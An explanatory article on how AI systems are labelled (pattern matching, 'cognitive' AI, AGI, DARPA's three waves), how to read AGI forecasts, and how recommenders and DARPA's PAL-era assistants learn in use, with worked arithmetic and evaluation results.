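# Pattern-matching AI, learning AI and artificial general intelligence: how the lines are drawn and why forecasts disagree

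## The three labels and the terms they rest on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for work such as recognising faces, recommending films, translating and writing. Popular accounts often sort these systems into three kinds. Pattern matchers find regularities in past data and apply them to new cases; the usual example is a streaming service's recommendation engine. In these accounts, "cognitive" systems keep learning while people use them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would have the range of a human mind and learn new things as quickly as a person does.

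The three labels have separate origins, and the people who coined them were sorting machines for different purposes, although the labels look like steps in a progression when listed together. A second beginner's guide will probably give a different set of three labels. IBM sorts AI by capability into narrow, general and super, and counts only narrow AI as real. Coursera, the online course company, gives the same three and adds a scheme from the researcher Arend Hintze that begins with "reactive machines", which have no memory. A table in UNLV's *What is AI?*, a university help page, lists Netflix's recommender as a reactive machine, along with the chess computer Deep Blue. That classification is odd because recommenders use records of what customers did before, according to Coursera's description.

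### Narrow AI and AGI

Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel gave chess, medical diagnosis and theorem proving as examples, and thought that nearly the whole field was working on such tasks. They didn't deny that some of these programs were extremely good, but they argued that combining them wouldn't produce a whole mind, because the best way to build one faculty on its own is often a poor way to build it as part of a larger system.

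The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each destabilise the balance between great powers. By AGI he meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. They needn't be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they can replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

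The name spread independently of Gubrud's paper. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting label for Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) instead credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss himself. Goertzel's version is more believable because he doesn't claim to have coined the term.

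In a chapter of a book on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Pennachin and Goertzel listed five abilities that an AGI should have. It should solve problems without being restricted to one domain, in the sense that a human can. It should probably also be especially efficient in some domains, and use its general and specialised abilities together. It should learn from its environment, from other systems and from teachers, and it should get better at new types of problem as it gains experience of them. The last two abilities concern learning, and the chapter goes on to make learning a condition of intelligence itself, so a machine that could do everything a person can do today but never improved would not count as intelligent.

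It would pass under the international standard for AI vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) defines AGI as a type of system that "addresses a broad range of tasks" with satisfactory performance, and notes that many people reserve the term for systems that can do every task a human can. Neither version mentions learning. The "cognitive" trait in the popular division is therefore separate from AGI under the standard's definition, though it is a component of AGI under Pennachin and Goertzel's. More definitions have appeared since, and the field's founders never expected to settle on one. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume, treated the precise definition of AGI as part of what the field studies.

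### DARPA's three waves

The closest thing to an official three-part scheme comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Arati Prabhakar presented it when she was the agency's director, and John Launchbury, who ran the agency's information office, explained it at greater length in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*.

The first wave is handcrafted knowledge. Experts write down what they know as rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Launchbury's example is TurboTax, for which tax lawyers and accountants turned the tax code into rules that a program can apply to someone's wages. Such a program reasons well inside its domain but doesn't learn. It also copes badly with the messy physical world, as DARPA found when it invited teams to race driverless cars across about 150 miles of desert. In 2004 no car got further than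 eight miles, partly because the vision systems couldn't tell a shadow from a rock. Five cars finished in 2005, after the teams had started to use machine learning methods that treated sensor data probabilistically.

The second wave, statistical learning, is roughly what popular accounts call pattern matching. Engineers build a statistical model for a problem and train it on a lot of data. In *Powerful But Limited*, Prabhakar placed Apple's assistant Siri in this wave, along with AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Launchbury called these systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In one of his examples, an engineer imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda, and a vision system then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. DARPA (2018) added that second-wave systems need large amounts of good data, cannot explain their results and "do not adapt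 to changing conditions".

DARPA's third wave, contextual adaptation, was a research programme when the agency described it, and DARPA announced more than $2 billion for it in 2018. A third-wave system would build its own explanatory model of some part of the world and keep learning as it encountered new tasks. Launchbury used handwriting to show the difference. A second-wave system may need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read digits well, while a system with a model of how the hand moves to form a four or a nine might need only one or two.

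The waves classify machines by how they get their knowledge: people write it in as rules, training extracts it from data, or the machine works it out as it goes. The scheme doesn't include human-level performance or AGI. Later waves don't replace earlier ones either, since Launchbury credited first-wave methods with a recent success at finding flaws in software. The scheme is also dated. Prabhakar's slides describe second-wave systems as having "minimal reasoning ability", but that judgement predates today's large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) and is no guide to what they can do.

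### What people mean by "cognitive"

DARPA doesn't use the word "cognitive" in its accounts of the third wave. In the 2000s, the agency used it for office assistants that learned from their users, and companies have since given it at least two other meanings.

IBM uses "cognitive computing" to describe systems that assist people. Schneider and Smalley, in *Cognitive computing versus AI*, compare ordinary AI to a satnav that finds the fastest route, and a cognitive system to a travel guide that learns what its user likes and suggests the scenic road when the weather is good. A cognitive system should be adaptive, interactive and sensitive to context, and should keep track of earlier exchanges. Above all, it should inform human decisions rather than make them. Schneider and Smalley concede that the exact parameters are "not strictly defined".

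Peter Voss, who heads the company Aigo.ai, wants nearly the opposite. In *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, he requires a cognitive system to learn and generalise in real time from incomplete data, and to reason and decide by itself without needing a human to check it. He thinks this approach will lead to AGI and large language models will not. He writes that DARPA calls cognitive AI the third "and final" wave, but Prabhakar's slide is headed "Three waves of AI technology (so far)". Voss also has a product of this kind to promote, and he declares the main technical problems solved in "at least one" system without giving a test result, so his essay isn't evidence that the alternative works. His criticism of language models may still be right, and much of the disagreement over AGI dates depends on whether it is.

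Both uses involve some idea of adapting to experience, but they differ over who decides. The ISO/IEC standard doesn't settle the matter, because "cognitive AI" is not among its 35 general AI terms. "Cognitive computing" is, but it means systems that let people and machines "interact more naturally". Learning in use has a separate entry, "continuous learning". A buyer therefore learns nothing technical from hearing a product called cognitive AI. The product might learn in use, converse smoothly, or only advise.

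### Training, weights, deployment and context

To tell whether a system learns in use, one has to know where it could store what it learns. A model stores most of what it learns in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A simple junk-mail filter, for example, might give a weight to each word typical of junk mail, add up the weights in a message and discard it if the total is more than 1. If "prize" has a weight of 0.9 and "urgent" has a weight of 0.4, a message with both words scores 1.3 and is discarded. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell what any one of them is for just by looking at it.

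Training is the process that sets the weights. Launchbury gives the example of software that learns to tell his face from his son's in photographs, without anyone writing rules about features such as noses. The weights start out random, so the first answers are wrong. The program compares each answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this with other pictures, perhaps 100,000 times.

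The mail filter also shows how later training can cause new errors. Suppose it has blocked a school's message headed "Urgent: prize-giving moved to Friday". A few corrections bring "prize" down to 0.7 and "urgent" to 0.2, the total falls to 0.9, and the school's message gets through, but so does the next scam that relies on the same two words. Each weight affects many cases, so a change made for a new case can cause errors on old ones. In a large network, such changes can wipe out whole skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Acquiring new knowledge or skills one after another without losing the earlier ones is called continual learning, and it remains an unsolved problem.

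Deployment is the period in which people use the trained model. For a translation app, it begins when the maker releases the app to the public. From then on the weights may stay the same, however many menus travellers translate. The app can still improve if its maker retrains it and sends out an update, but the learning then happens during the maker's retraining, not on the phone.

In-context learning requires no change to the model's weights. If someone pastes three of her old thank-you notes into a chatbot and asks for a fourth in the same style, the chatbot matches the tone by using the notes in the conversation. If she starts a new conversation without them, the tone is lost unless the surrounding software has saved something and puts it back in. Voss lists other ways to work around fixed weights, such as connecting the model to a database or letting it search the web, and he is right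 that these leave the model itself unchanged. People disagree about whether a lasting store of notes outside the weights should count as learning, so it is best to say each time where the change is kept.

### Three questions to put to any system

The labels mix up method, learning and ability, so it is clearer to ask three separate questions about a system. How wide is its range? Does it change with use, and if so, does the change last and help? How does it compare with people, and with which people?

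A pocket calculator and an early language model, both examples from Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), show why a machine's range and level need to be judged separately. The calculator beats every human alive at long division and can do almost nothing else. The first large language models could barely string a paragraph together, yet they could give some sort of answer to questions about cookery, law or football. A machine can therefore have a high level and a narrow range, or the reverse, and improving one doesn't imply improving the other. Neither machine learned anything lasting from its users.

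Launchbury's example of a system that did change with use is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter to talk with the public. People deliberately sent it offensive messages, it began to produce offensive messages itself, and Microsoft took it down after 24 hours. Popular accounts rank the ability to change with use above pattern matching, but in Tay's case the changes made the system worse.

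People who agree on all the facts about a system can still disagree about its label if they give these questions different weight. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He bases this on range, arguing that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that there is no end to what one can ask of a language model. IBM classes ChatGPT as narrow AI because it does a single task, text-based chat. That seems hard to defend, since a solicitor who worked entirely by email would also be doing a single task by that count. But Agüera y Arcas sets the bar for level so low that calling a machine "AGI" no longer indicates whether it can do a job. Human range is limited too, so generality is a matter of degree for people as well as machines. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people estimate probabilities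 poorly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast of AGI includes an event, a median date, a range and often a condition, but most headlines report only the date. Suppose a forecaster says 2036, with an 80% range of 2029 to 2075, for software that can do any desk job as well as a typical worker, provided that no government halts the training of large models. If the event were a harder test than desk jobs, her date would be later even though her view of the technology hadn't changed. The median, 2036, is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not. Her range leaves a one in ten chance that it happens before 2029 and a one in ten chance that it happens after 2075 or never. These dates all assume that there is no halt. If she thinks a halt has a 30% chance, and that under a halt the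 chance of success by 2036 is only 10%, then her overall chance for 2036 is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%, so her unconditional median must be later. For a group, the median is the middle answer, which may be the view of only one member. If four panellists say 2030, one says 2036 and four say 2060, the panel's median is 2036.

Many recent forecasts extend a trend, so they also depend on the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and the forecast event is completing a task that takes one working month, about 160 hours. That requires a little over seven doublings, which would take about two and a half years if each took four months, and more than four years if each took seven.

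## Recommender systems: matching patterns and learning from every click

A recommender predicts what each user will choose or like and ranks items by those predictions. Most of this is pattern matching, but some recommenders also change their weights while people are using them. Popular accounts treat that ability as what makes a system "cognitive". The arithmetic for both the matching and the weight changes is short enough to do by hand.

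### Tastes as lists of numbers

A recommender system can guess what someone will like from descriptions of the items. For the internet radio service Pandora, trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering instead uses only records of what people did. If Joe likes three films, the system looks for other people who liked the same three and suggests whatever else they enjoyed. According to *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009), collaborative filtering is generally more accurate, but it can't do anything useful with a film that nobody has rated or a customer who has rated nothing, which is known as the "cold start" problem.

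Matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering, gives every user and every film a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors are all the same length, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and each position stands for some quality. The film's number shows how much of that quality the film has, and the user's number shows how much she likes it. To predict a rating, the system multiplies the two lists position by position, sums the results (the "dot product") and adds the average rating.

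Training finds the numbers that best reproduce the existing ratings, without anyone choosing which qualities those numbers represent, and people can try to interpret them afterwards. When Koren and colleagues plotted the two most important qualities in Netflix's data, one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads. The other ran from mainstream formula films to quirky independent ones. *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle of both.

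Much of the variation in ratings arises because some films are better liked than others and some people are harsher critics, not because of how well a person and a film match. In one of Koren and colleagues' examples, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe usually gives 0.3 less. Together, these predict that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars, and the vectors only have to account for the difference between that prediction and his actual rating.

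The method became famous through a contest. In 2006 Netflix released more than 100 million ratings, which about 500,000 customers had given to more than 17,000 films, and offered $1 million to the first team to beat its own system by 10%. Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, roughly the size of a typical mistake in stars, with big mistakes counting extra. Its system scored 0.9514, so the winner needed 0.8563, about a tenth of a star less. Koren, Bell and Volinsky's team was 8.43% better than Netflix in 2007 and, together with another team, 9.46% better in 2008. They combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from versions of matrix factorization. A combined team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos then won the prize with a solution that kept all the 2008 predictors and added new ones (Koren, 2009, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*).

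### One rating, one update

Suppose the average rating is 3.6 and the vectors have only two numbers, which happen to stand for humour and suspense. A user's vector is (1.0, 0.5), so she likes humour a lot and suspense somewhat. A film's vector is (0.8, -0.2), so it is funny and not very tense. The dot product is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (-0.2) = 0.7, and the system predicts 3.6 + 0.7 = 4.3 stars.

She gives the film 5 stars, so the error is 0.7. The training rule changes her vector in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

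new user vector = old user vector + learning rate × error × film vector

With a learning rate of 0.1, the amount to add is 0.1 × 0.7 × (0.8, -0.2), or (0.056, -0.014). Her vector becomes (1.056, 0.486), and the prediction for the same film rises to about 4.35. (The rule that Koren and colleagues give also shrinks the numbers a little at each step, which discourages the model from memorising the ratings it has seen. The example leaves that out.)

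The method is designed to move the prediction only a small part of the way to 5, because one rating is weak evidence and she may just have been in a good mood. The update also changes her predicted ratings for films she has never seen. For a tense drama with few jokes, at (-0.6, 0.4), her predicted rating falls from 3.2 to 3.16. In the full method, the vector of the film she rated moves too, to (0.87, -0.165), which changes every other customer's predicted rating for it.

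Using the same arithmetic, engineers can run the update over stored ratings before release and then freeze the result, or they can run it again after every click. In the second case, the recommender learns in deployment by changing its weights, which include the users' vectors.

A model can account for changing tastes without learning from new data. Koren and colleagues also let a user's vector vary with the date, since a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later, and this made their predictions more accurate. But they fitted those changes to a fixed set of old ratings, so the model could not detect changes in taste after the data ended.

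### YouTube's two stages

A service with 17,000 films can score all of them for each customer, but YouTube had millions of videos in 2016, and users were uploading hours of new video every second. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how Google split the work into two stages. A fast model picks a few hundred candidates, and a more detailed model scores and ranks them. The models had about a billion weights and trained on hundreds of billions of examples, according to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog summary that quotes the paper at length.

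The candidate stage replaced an earlier system based on matrix factorization. It still has a vector for every video, but the network now computes the user's vector. It averages the vectors of the videos she has watched, separately averages those of her searches, and combines both averages with facts such as her location. It then finds the videos whose vectors best match hers.

In this design, watching another video can change what she sees next without changing any of the network's weights, because her watch history is part of the input. The effect lasts only as long as the record does. YouTube tells users that the homepage relies mainly on their watch history and that they can delete it.

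The ranking stage uses hundreds of facts about the user and each candidate video to predict how long the user would watch it. Google chose watch time over clicks because ranking by clicks promotes "clickbait", videos with misleading titles that people soon abandon. During training, the engineers weighted each clicked video by its watch time, so a ten-minute view counted ten times as much as a one-minute view.

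YouTube's users preferred new videos, but the models tended to favour older ones because they learned from old data. To correct this, the engineers included the age of each training example among the inputs, then set the age to zero when making a live prediction, so that the model would predict what people watch now. The Morning Paper reports that this made a big difference. The method helps the model make better use of old data, but the model still needs new training to take account of something that happened this morning.

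### Monolith: training that continues after release

In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a recommender system that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, built to keep training while in use. They argue that language and images hardly change over a human lifetime, while a person's interests can shift from one minute to the next, so a recommender goes out of date much faster than an image classifier. They name the product as BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance offers to other businesses, and don't mention TikTok.

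Monolith keeps two copies of its weights. The serving copy answers users' requests, and the training copy learns from what users do. When the system shows someone an item, it stores the information it used to make the prediction. That person's click or purchase arrives later in a separate stream (a purchase can take days), and a program called a joiner matches it to the stored information. Each match becomes a training example. The training copy adjusts its weights, using the same general method as in the example above, and periodically sends the new values to the serving copy.

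The models take up several terabytes, so copying them in full each time would be impractical. Most of that space holds vectors for individual users and items, and only a few of those change in a given minute, so Monolith sends just the changed vectors, about once a minute. If 100,000 vectors change and each takes four kilobytes, it sends about 400 megabytes. The weights of the shared network, which every prediction uses, change more slowly, and Monolith updates them once a day when traffic is low.

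To find out how much frequent updates help, Liu and colleagues first ran a simulation on a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks from the company Criteo. They trained a model on five days and treated the last two as a live stream. The model predicted the clicks in each slice of the stream before training on it. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen clicked ad a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one, which is 50% for random guessing.

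| Time between refreshes | AUC with online training | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Online training helped at every interval, but only slightly, and a refresh every five hours gave most of the benefit. Shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but these figures only weakly support going below an hour.

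Their live test showed a much larger gain than the simulation. For seven days they compared online training with batch training on one of ByteDance's advertising models, and the daily improvement in AUC from online training was between 14.0% and 18.1%. They give the percentages without the AUC scores behind them, so it is hard to say why the gain was so much larger. The ads in the live test may have changed faster, or the batch model may have been badly out of date. Online training did better in both tests, but the simulation is easier to interpret.

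ByteDance can train a model this often partly because most of the weights in Monolith are each specific to one user or item, so an update for Joe has little effect on everyone else. In the junk-mail filter, different messages relied on the same weights, so correcting one error caused another.

Many recommenders save memory by letting some users or items share a vector. Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of this sharing on MovieLens, a public collection of 25 million film ratings. They reduced the number of distinct user vectors by about 8% and film vectors by about 3%. The model with shared vectors made worse predictions than the one without them from the first round of training onwards. A chatbot's weights have no separate section for each user and are usually fixed between releases. To save space, Monolith deletes the vector of any user or video that has been inactive for long enough.

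### How a recommender shapes its own data

A recommender learns from clicks, but people can only click on what they see, and the recommender decides much of what they see. Suppose someone would click on half the cooking videos and half the jazz videos she is shown. By chance, her early clicks were mostly on cooking, so the system fills eight of her ten slots with cooking and two with jazz. She clicks on four cooking videos and one jazz video. A system that only counts clicks will score her interest in cooking four times as high as her interest in jazz and keep the same split tomorrow, when her new clicks will seem to confirm that score.

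Every click in that log is genuine. Dividing clicks by the number of videos shown would correct the mistake about jazz, since four out of eight is the same rate as one out of two. It wouldn't help with chess if the system has never shown her a chess video. Learning from every click doesn't solve this either, and may make it worse, because a lopsided selection of videos in the morning can affect what she sees in the afternoon.

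One remedy is to collect data that the recommender didn't produce. YouTube trained its 2016 models on all watches, including those that didn't follow a recommendation, according to *Covington 2016*, a set of reader's notes on the paper. If she finds a chess video through a friend's link, the system has some evidence about her interest in chess. Another remedy is to let the model propose videos the old system wouldn't have shown and estimate how she would react to them. The Chinese video app Kuaishou does this in a newer kind of recommender that works much like a language model.

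### Videos as words

In principle, a recommender can predict the next video from the previous ones, as a language model does with words. The difficulty is the size of the vocabulary. A language model chooses from a fixed list of word pieces, while Kuaishou has billions of videos and keeps receiving more.

Engineers get round this by representing each video with a few codes, together called its semantic ID. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes Kuaishou's version. The system first turns a video's caption, speech, cover image and a few frames into vectors. An algorithm then sorts all the videos into clusters, and the number of a video's nearest cluster becomes its first code. To get the second code, the algorithm subtracts the centre of that cluster from the video's vector and clusters the remainders. It repeats this step for the third. With 8,192 clusters at each level, three codes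 allow about 550 billion combinations.

The codes run from coarse to fine, so similar videos tend to begin with the same code. A new video gets its codes from its content, so the model can use what it has learned about similar videos before anyone has watched the new one, which eases the cold start problem. To recommend a video, the model predicts the first code, then the second, then the third, and software looks up the video that matches. Sometimes no video matches, just as a chatbot can name a book that doesn't exist.

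OneRec uses a single model in place of separate stages for selection and ranking. By Kuaishou's own figures, this increased viewing slightly and reduced operating costs far more. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a 1.6% increase in watch time. In the later technical report, people spent 0.54% longer in the main app and 1.24% longer in its Lite version, with OneRec handling about a quarter of requests. Its operating expenses were 10.6% of those of the old pipeline, which had used more than half its serving resources on communication and storage.

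A recommender designed like a language model still has the feedback loop. The *OneRec Technical Report* says that a model trained only to predict past choices can't surpass the old recommender, because that system picked the videos people were choosing from. OneRec therefore has a second stage of training, which runs on live data. For each of 1% of the users in that data, OneRec generates 512 possible videos, and a separate reward model estimates how much the user would like each one. OneRec is then updated to make it more likely to generate the videos that scored above the group's average and less likely to generate the others. This lets it learn about videos that the old system didn't show to that person. But the reward model learned from people's reactions to videos that Kuaishou had shown them, so it can carry over some of the same gaps.

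YouTube went further and started from an actual language model. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, added the codes for videos to the vocabulary of small versions of Google's Gemini, then trained the models on watch histories and on text about the videos. In an example from AI Engineer's (2025) account of a talk about the project, the model receives the codes for a tennis video and a request for its title, and learns to produce the title. In the final stage, the model learns to predict which video a user will click on.

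He and colleagues tested whether Gemini's general knowledge was the main advantage by training four versions of the same network, with and without Gemini's weights as a starting point, and with and without the extra training on YouTube's data. All four had the final stage. They measured how often the video that someone watched the next day was among the model's top ten suggestions.

| Starting weights | Without extra YouTube training | With extra YouTube training |
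|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Starting from Gemini's weights helped in both cases, but most of the improvement came from the extra training on YouTube users' behavior. For models that had this training, starting from Gemini added just 0.01.

PLUM also keeps learning after release, as YouTube continuously fine-tunes it on new engagement data. This takes roughly 250 million examples a day, while the older system needs several billion. Engineers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, but He and colleagues kept it constant in their study of model sizes, partly because training in production has no planned end.

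A live test added PLUM's suggestions to YouTube's pool of candidates and compared the result with giving the best existing model the same number of extra places. Views rose by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, YouTube's short videos. PLUM also recommended a much wider range of videos: 95% of its recommendations were spread across 2.6 times as many different long videos as the existing model's, and 13 times as many Shorts. That should weaken the feedback loop somewhat, since a video has to be seen before it can produce any data.

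*OneMall* (2026) extends the design to Kuaishou's online shopping, and *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) extends it to advertising on ByteDance's Chinese video app.

### Narrow systems that learn in use

Monolith's range is narrow because it only predicts how people will respond to items. PLUM is a less obvious case because it started from a broad model. Before the final stage of training, it could still write text about videos, and He and colleagues monitored how much of its general language ability it lost. But its use in YouTube's recommendations is narrow, because there it produces codes for videos.

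Both systems update their weights as people use them. The evidence that this helps is better for Monolith, because Liu and colleagues compared it with a version that didn't keep learning. Neither group compared its system with a person, so we can say little about how the systems compare with people except on speed. Kuaishou's recommender has to handle more than 400,000 requests a second and answer each in under half a second. No human staff could do that, but it doesn't show that the system's choices are better than a good friend's.

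A recommender can therefore be a narrow pattern matcher and still learn in deployment, so the first two popular categories overlap. Monolith learns only more facts of the same kind. It can learn that Joe no longer likes war films, but no number of clicks will teach it to translate a menu, and Voss would also point out that it doesn't reason. These limits restrict what it can learn and do with its knowledge, but it still learns in use. To exclude recommenders, the definition of a cognitive system would have to require learning new kinds of task.

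## DARPA's assistants of 2003–2008: "cognitive" as learning from the user

In 2003, years before it sorted AI into three waves, DARPA began funding office software that would learn from its users, under a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). That November, a notice in SAM Daily (2003), which lists US government contracts, invited bids to evaluate PAL independently. It described the programme's goal as a computer system that would learn to adapt to its user "instead of the other way around".

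DARPA called such systems cognitive. Its web page for the programme, *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, listed six abilities of a cognitive system: reasoning, learning from experience, taking instructions, explaining what it is doing, reflecting on its experience and coping with surprises. The yearly tests concentrated on learning. Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues (2006), who worked on one of PAL's two projects, went further. In *The RADAR Test Methodology*, they called the presence of learning "the main distinction" when people describe an assistant as cognitive, and contrasted such assistants with the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word, which had only the knowledge its programmers had put in and soon stopped being useful.

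### What the assistants would do in an office

The research institute SRI International led the larger project, CALO ("Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes"). According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a short history of the project, PAL cost $150 million over five years and involved more than 300 researchers.

In MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007), SRI's Adam Cheyer explained that CALO was meant to work out from email patterns which people and projects mattered to its user, and sort her information accordingly. It would also transcribe meetings and turn them into to-do lists and appointments. The user could teach it a routine, such as buying books online or finding a bed-and-breakfast that met certain conditions. Learning a routine this way goes beyond what a recommender learns from clicks, because the user adds a new kind of task after the engineers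 have finished.

CALO's calendar component, PTIME, was closer to a recommender. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) gives "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim" as a typical request. PTIME treats the day, time and guests as preferences it can relax if necessary, and typically offers about ten possible schedules, some of which may move other meetings. When the user picks one, PTIME compares it with the ones she passed over and updates its model of her preferences, which it uses for the next request.

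Carnegie Mellon University ran the other project, RADAR, which dealt mainly with email. In Computerworld's *The cognitive personal assistant*, Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon described it as an assistant for "any busy manager who's overloaded with requests". *RADAR*, a 2008 paper by Freed, Carbonell and colleagues, explains how it worked. Suppose someone emails to ask for a new phone number on John Doe's web page. RADAR identifies the message as a task, picks the form for changing a person's details, fills in the name and number, and shows the form beside the message. If everything is right, the user presses "Submit". If RADAR has chosen the wrong person, she corrects the name, and her correction becomes a training example. The designers preferred a missing prediction to a wrong one, because a user who finds an empty field only has to fill it in, as she would have done without RADAR.

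However, RADAR detected only tasks from a known set of types. It could get better at recognising a request for a meeting room, but if its user took over the payroll, it could not identify payroll work as a new type of task on its own.

### Learning in the wild

A demonstration of a learning assistant can easily mislead, because the engineers may have supplied the knowledge that makes it look clever. PAL's researchers therefore counted only "learning in the wild", which happens through daily use and the program's ordinary screens. In an example from Steinfeld and colleagues, RADAR determines that it needs the capacity of a particular room and asks the user, who looks it up and types it in. That counts as learning in the wild, but copying the specifications of every campus building into RADAR at once does not.

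The system stores the same number in both cases. The important difference is whether it can get that number from someone with no technical training. Dave Gunning, who managed RADAR for DARPA, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that this approach was radical because most machine learning methods would need rethinking to work interactively while people used them.

### CALO's yearly test

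CALO was evaluated with an exam for which its developers knew the types of question but not the questions themselves. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), a retrospective on PTIME, gave the first account of this attempt to measure learning. An independent evaluator wrote the question templates, including about 60 on time management. For one template, CALO had to rank several possible times for a particular meeting by how suitable they were, given the schedules and locations of the likely attendees.

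People then used CALO for a week, doing their regular work in a place set aside for the test, with guidance such as to arrange and attend a certain number of meetings. Afterwards the evaluator selected some of the templates (nine on time management in the project's second year and two more in the third) and turned each into three questions about that week's data. Two versions of CALO answered them. One had what it had learned during the week, while the developers had removed the learning from the other, using a procedure the evaluator had approved for each template. Engineers could therefore write code for ranking meeting times in general, but CALO had to learn during the week that, for example, Kim dislikes early starts.

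Each answer earned between 0 and 4 points. For rankings, the evaluator used Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. It runs from -1 to 1, and the evaluator converted it to points:

score = 2 × (tau + 1)

If CALO ranks five meeting times and swaps two neighbouring ones but gets everything else right, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so tau is 0.8 and the score is 3.6 out of 4. A random ranking has an average tau of zero, which scores 2. Guessing could also score well on the multiple-choice questions. On a question with two possible answers, a program that always chose the first had an even chance of getting at least two out of three right.

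These flaws gave the version without learning undeserved points, so they probably made learning look less useful than it was. Other problems could have biased the result in either direction. Some questions had no objective answer, so the evaluator had to judge the answers after asking the participants. The participants came from the developers' own institution, for legal reasons. The test also measured learning only if the rest of CALO worked, because a slow or awkward program collects less data to learn from. Other components sometimes used so much memory that CALO became slow.

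### RADAR's conference crisis

RADAR's researchers tested the software by measuring how well strangers did a job with it. Each participant took over a four-day academic conference, with more than 130 talks and posters, from an organiser who could no longer do the work. Most of the conference rooms were unavailable for a day and a half, so the participant had to find other rooms, rearrange the schedule, change catering and equipment orders, correct the website and write a briefing for the conference chair. Of the 107 emails in the test, 42 were irrelevant.

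Steinfeld and colleagues recruited the participants through a university website. They had to be between 18 and 65, fluent in English and unconnected with the project. They received about half an hour of instruction and then worked for two hours, with bonuses of up to $20 for finishing the schedule, website and briefing. The researchers excluded some people, for instance for sleeping or because of serious software faults, which left 95 in three groups:

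- 29 used conventional tools, mainly Outlook and an Excel spreadsheet.
- 34 used RADAR without learning. It had its schedule optimiser and everything its programmers had built in, but nothing it had learned in the wild.
- 32 used the same RADAR with learning, after junior members of the team had trained it through its ordinary screens.

Outside evaluators designed the crisis and the scoring. The score ran from 0 to 1, with two-thirds for the schedule and a sixth each for the website and the briefing. Participants lost points for overspending and for asking too many people to give up their room reservations. A panel marked the briefings without knowing which tools the writers had used.

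In 2007 the same researchers rescored these sessions with a revised formula in *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System*. Freed and colleagues later reported a third-year test with new participants, some of whom used conventional tools with help from a human assistant.

| Test | Conventional tools | Conventional tools and human assistant | RADAR without learning | RADAR with learning |
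|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second year, first scoring | 0.507 | not tested | 0.534 | 0.633 |
| Second year, revised scoring | 0.452 | not tested | 0.492 | 0.605 |
| Third year | 0.409 | 0.525 | 0.534 | 0.705 |

Learning added 0.099 points in the first scoring, about 78% of RADAR's total advantage over conventional tools. The revised formula increased this to 0.113 points, or about 74% of a larger advantage. Differences of this size would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests if learning made no difference. (Freed and colleagues give another set of second-year figures, from 18 people in each group, in which learning added 0.121.)

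The evidence that RADAR helped without learning was weaker in the second year. Steinfeld and colleagues call the difference between RADAR without learning and conventional tools significant too, but in the first scoring its p-value was just under 0.088, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The group with conventional tools had also done the test in autumn 2005, months before the two RADAR groups.

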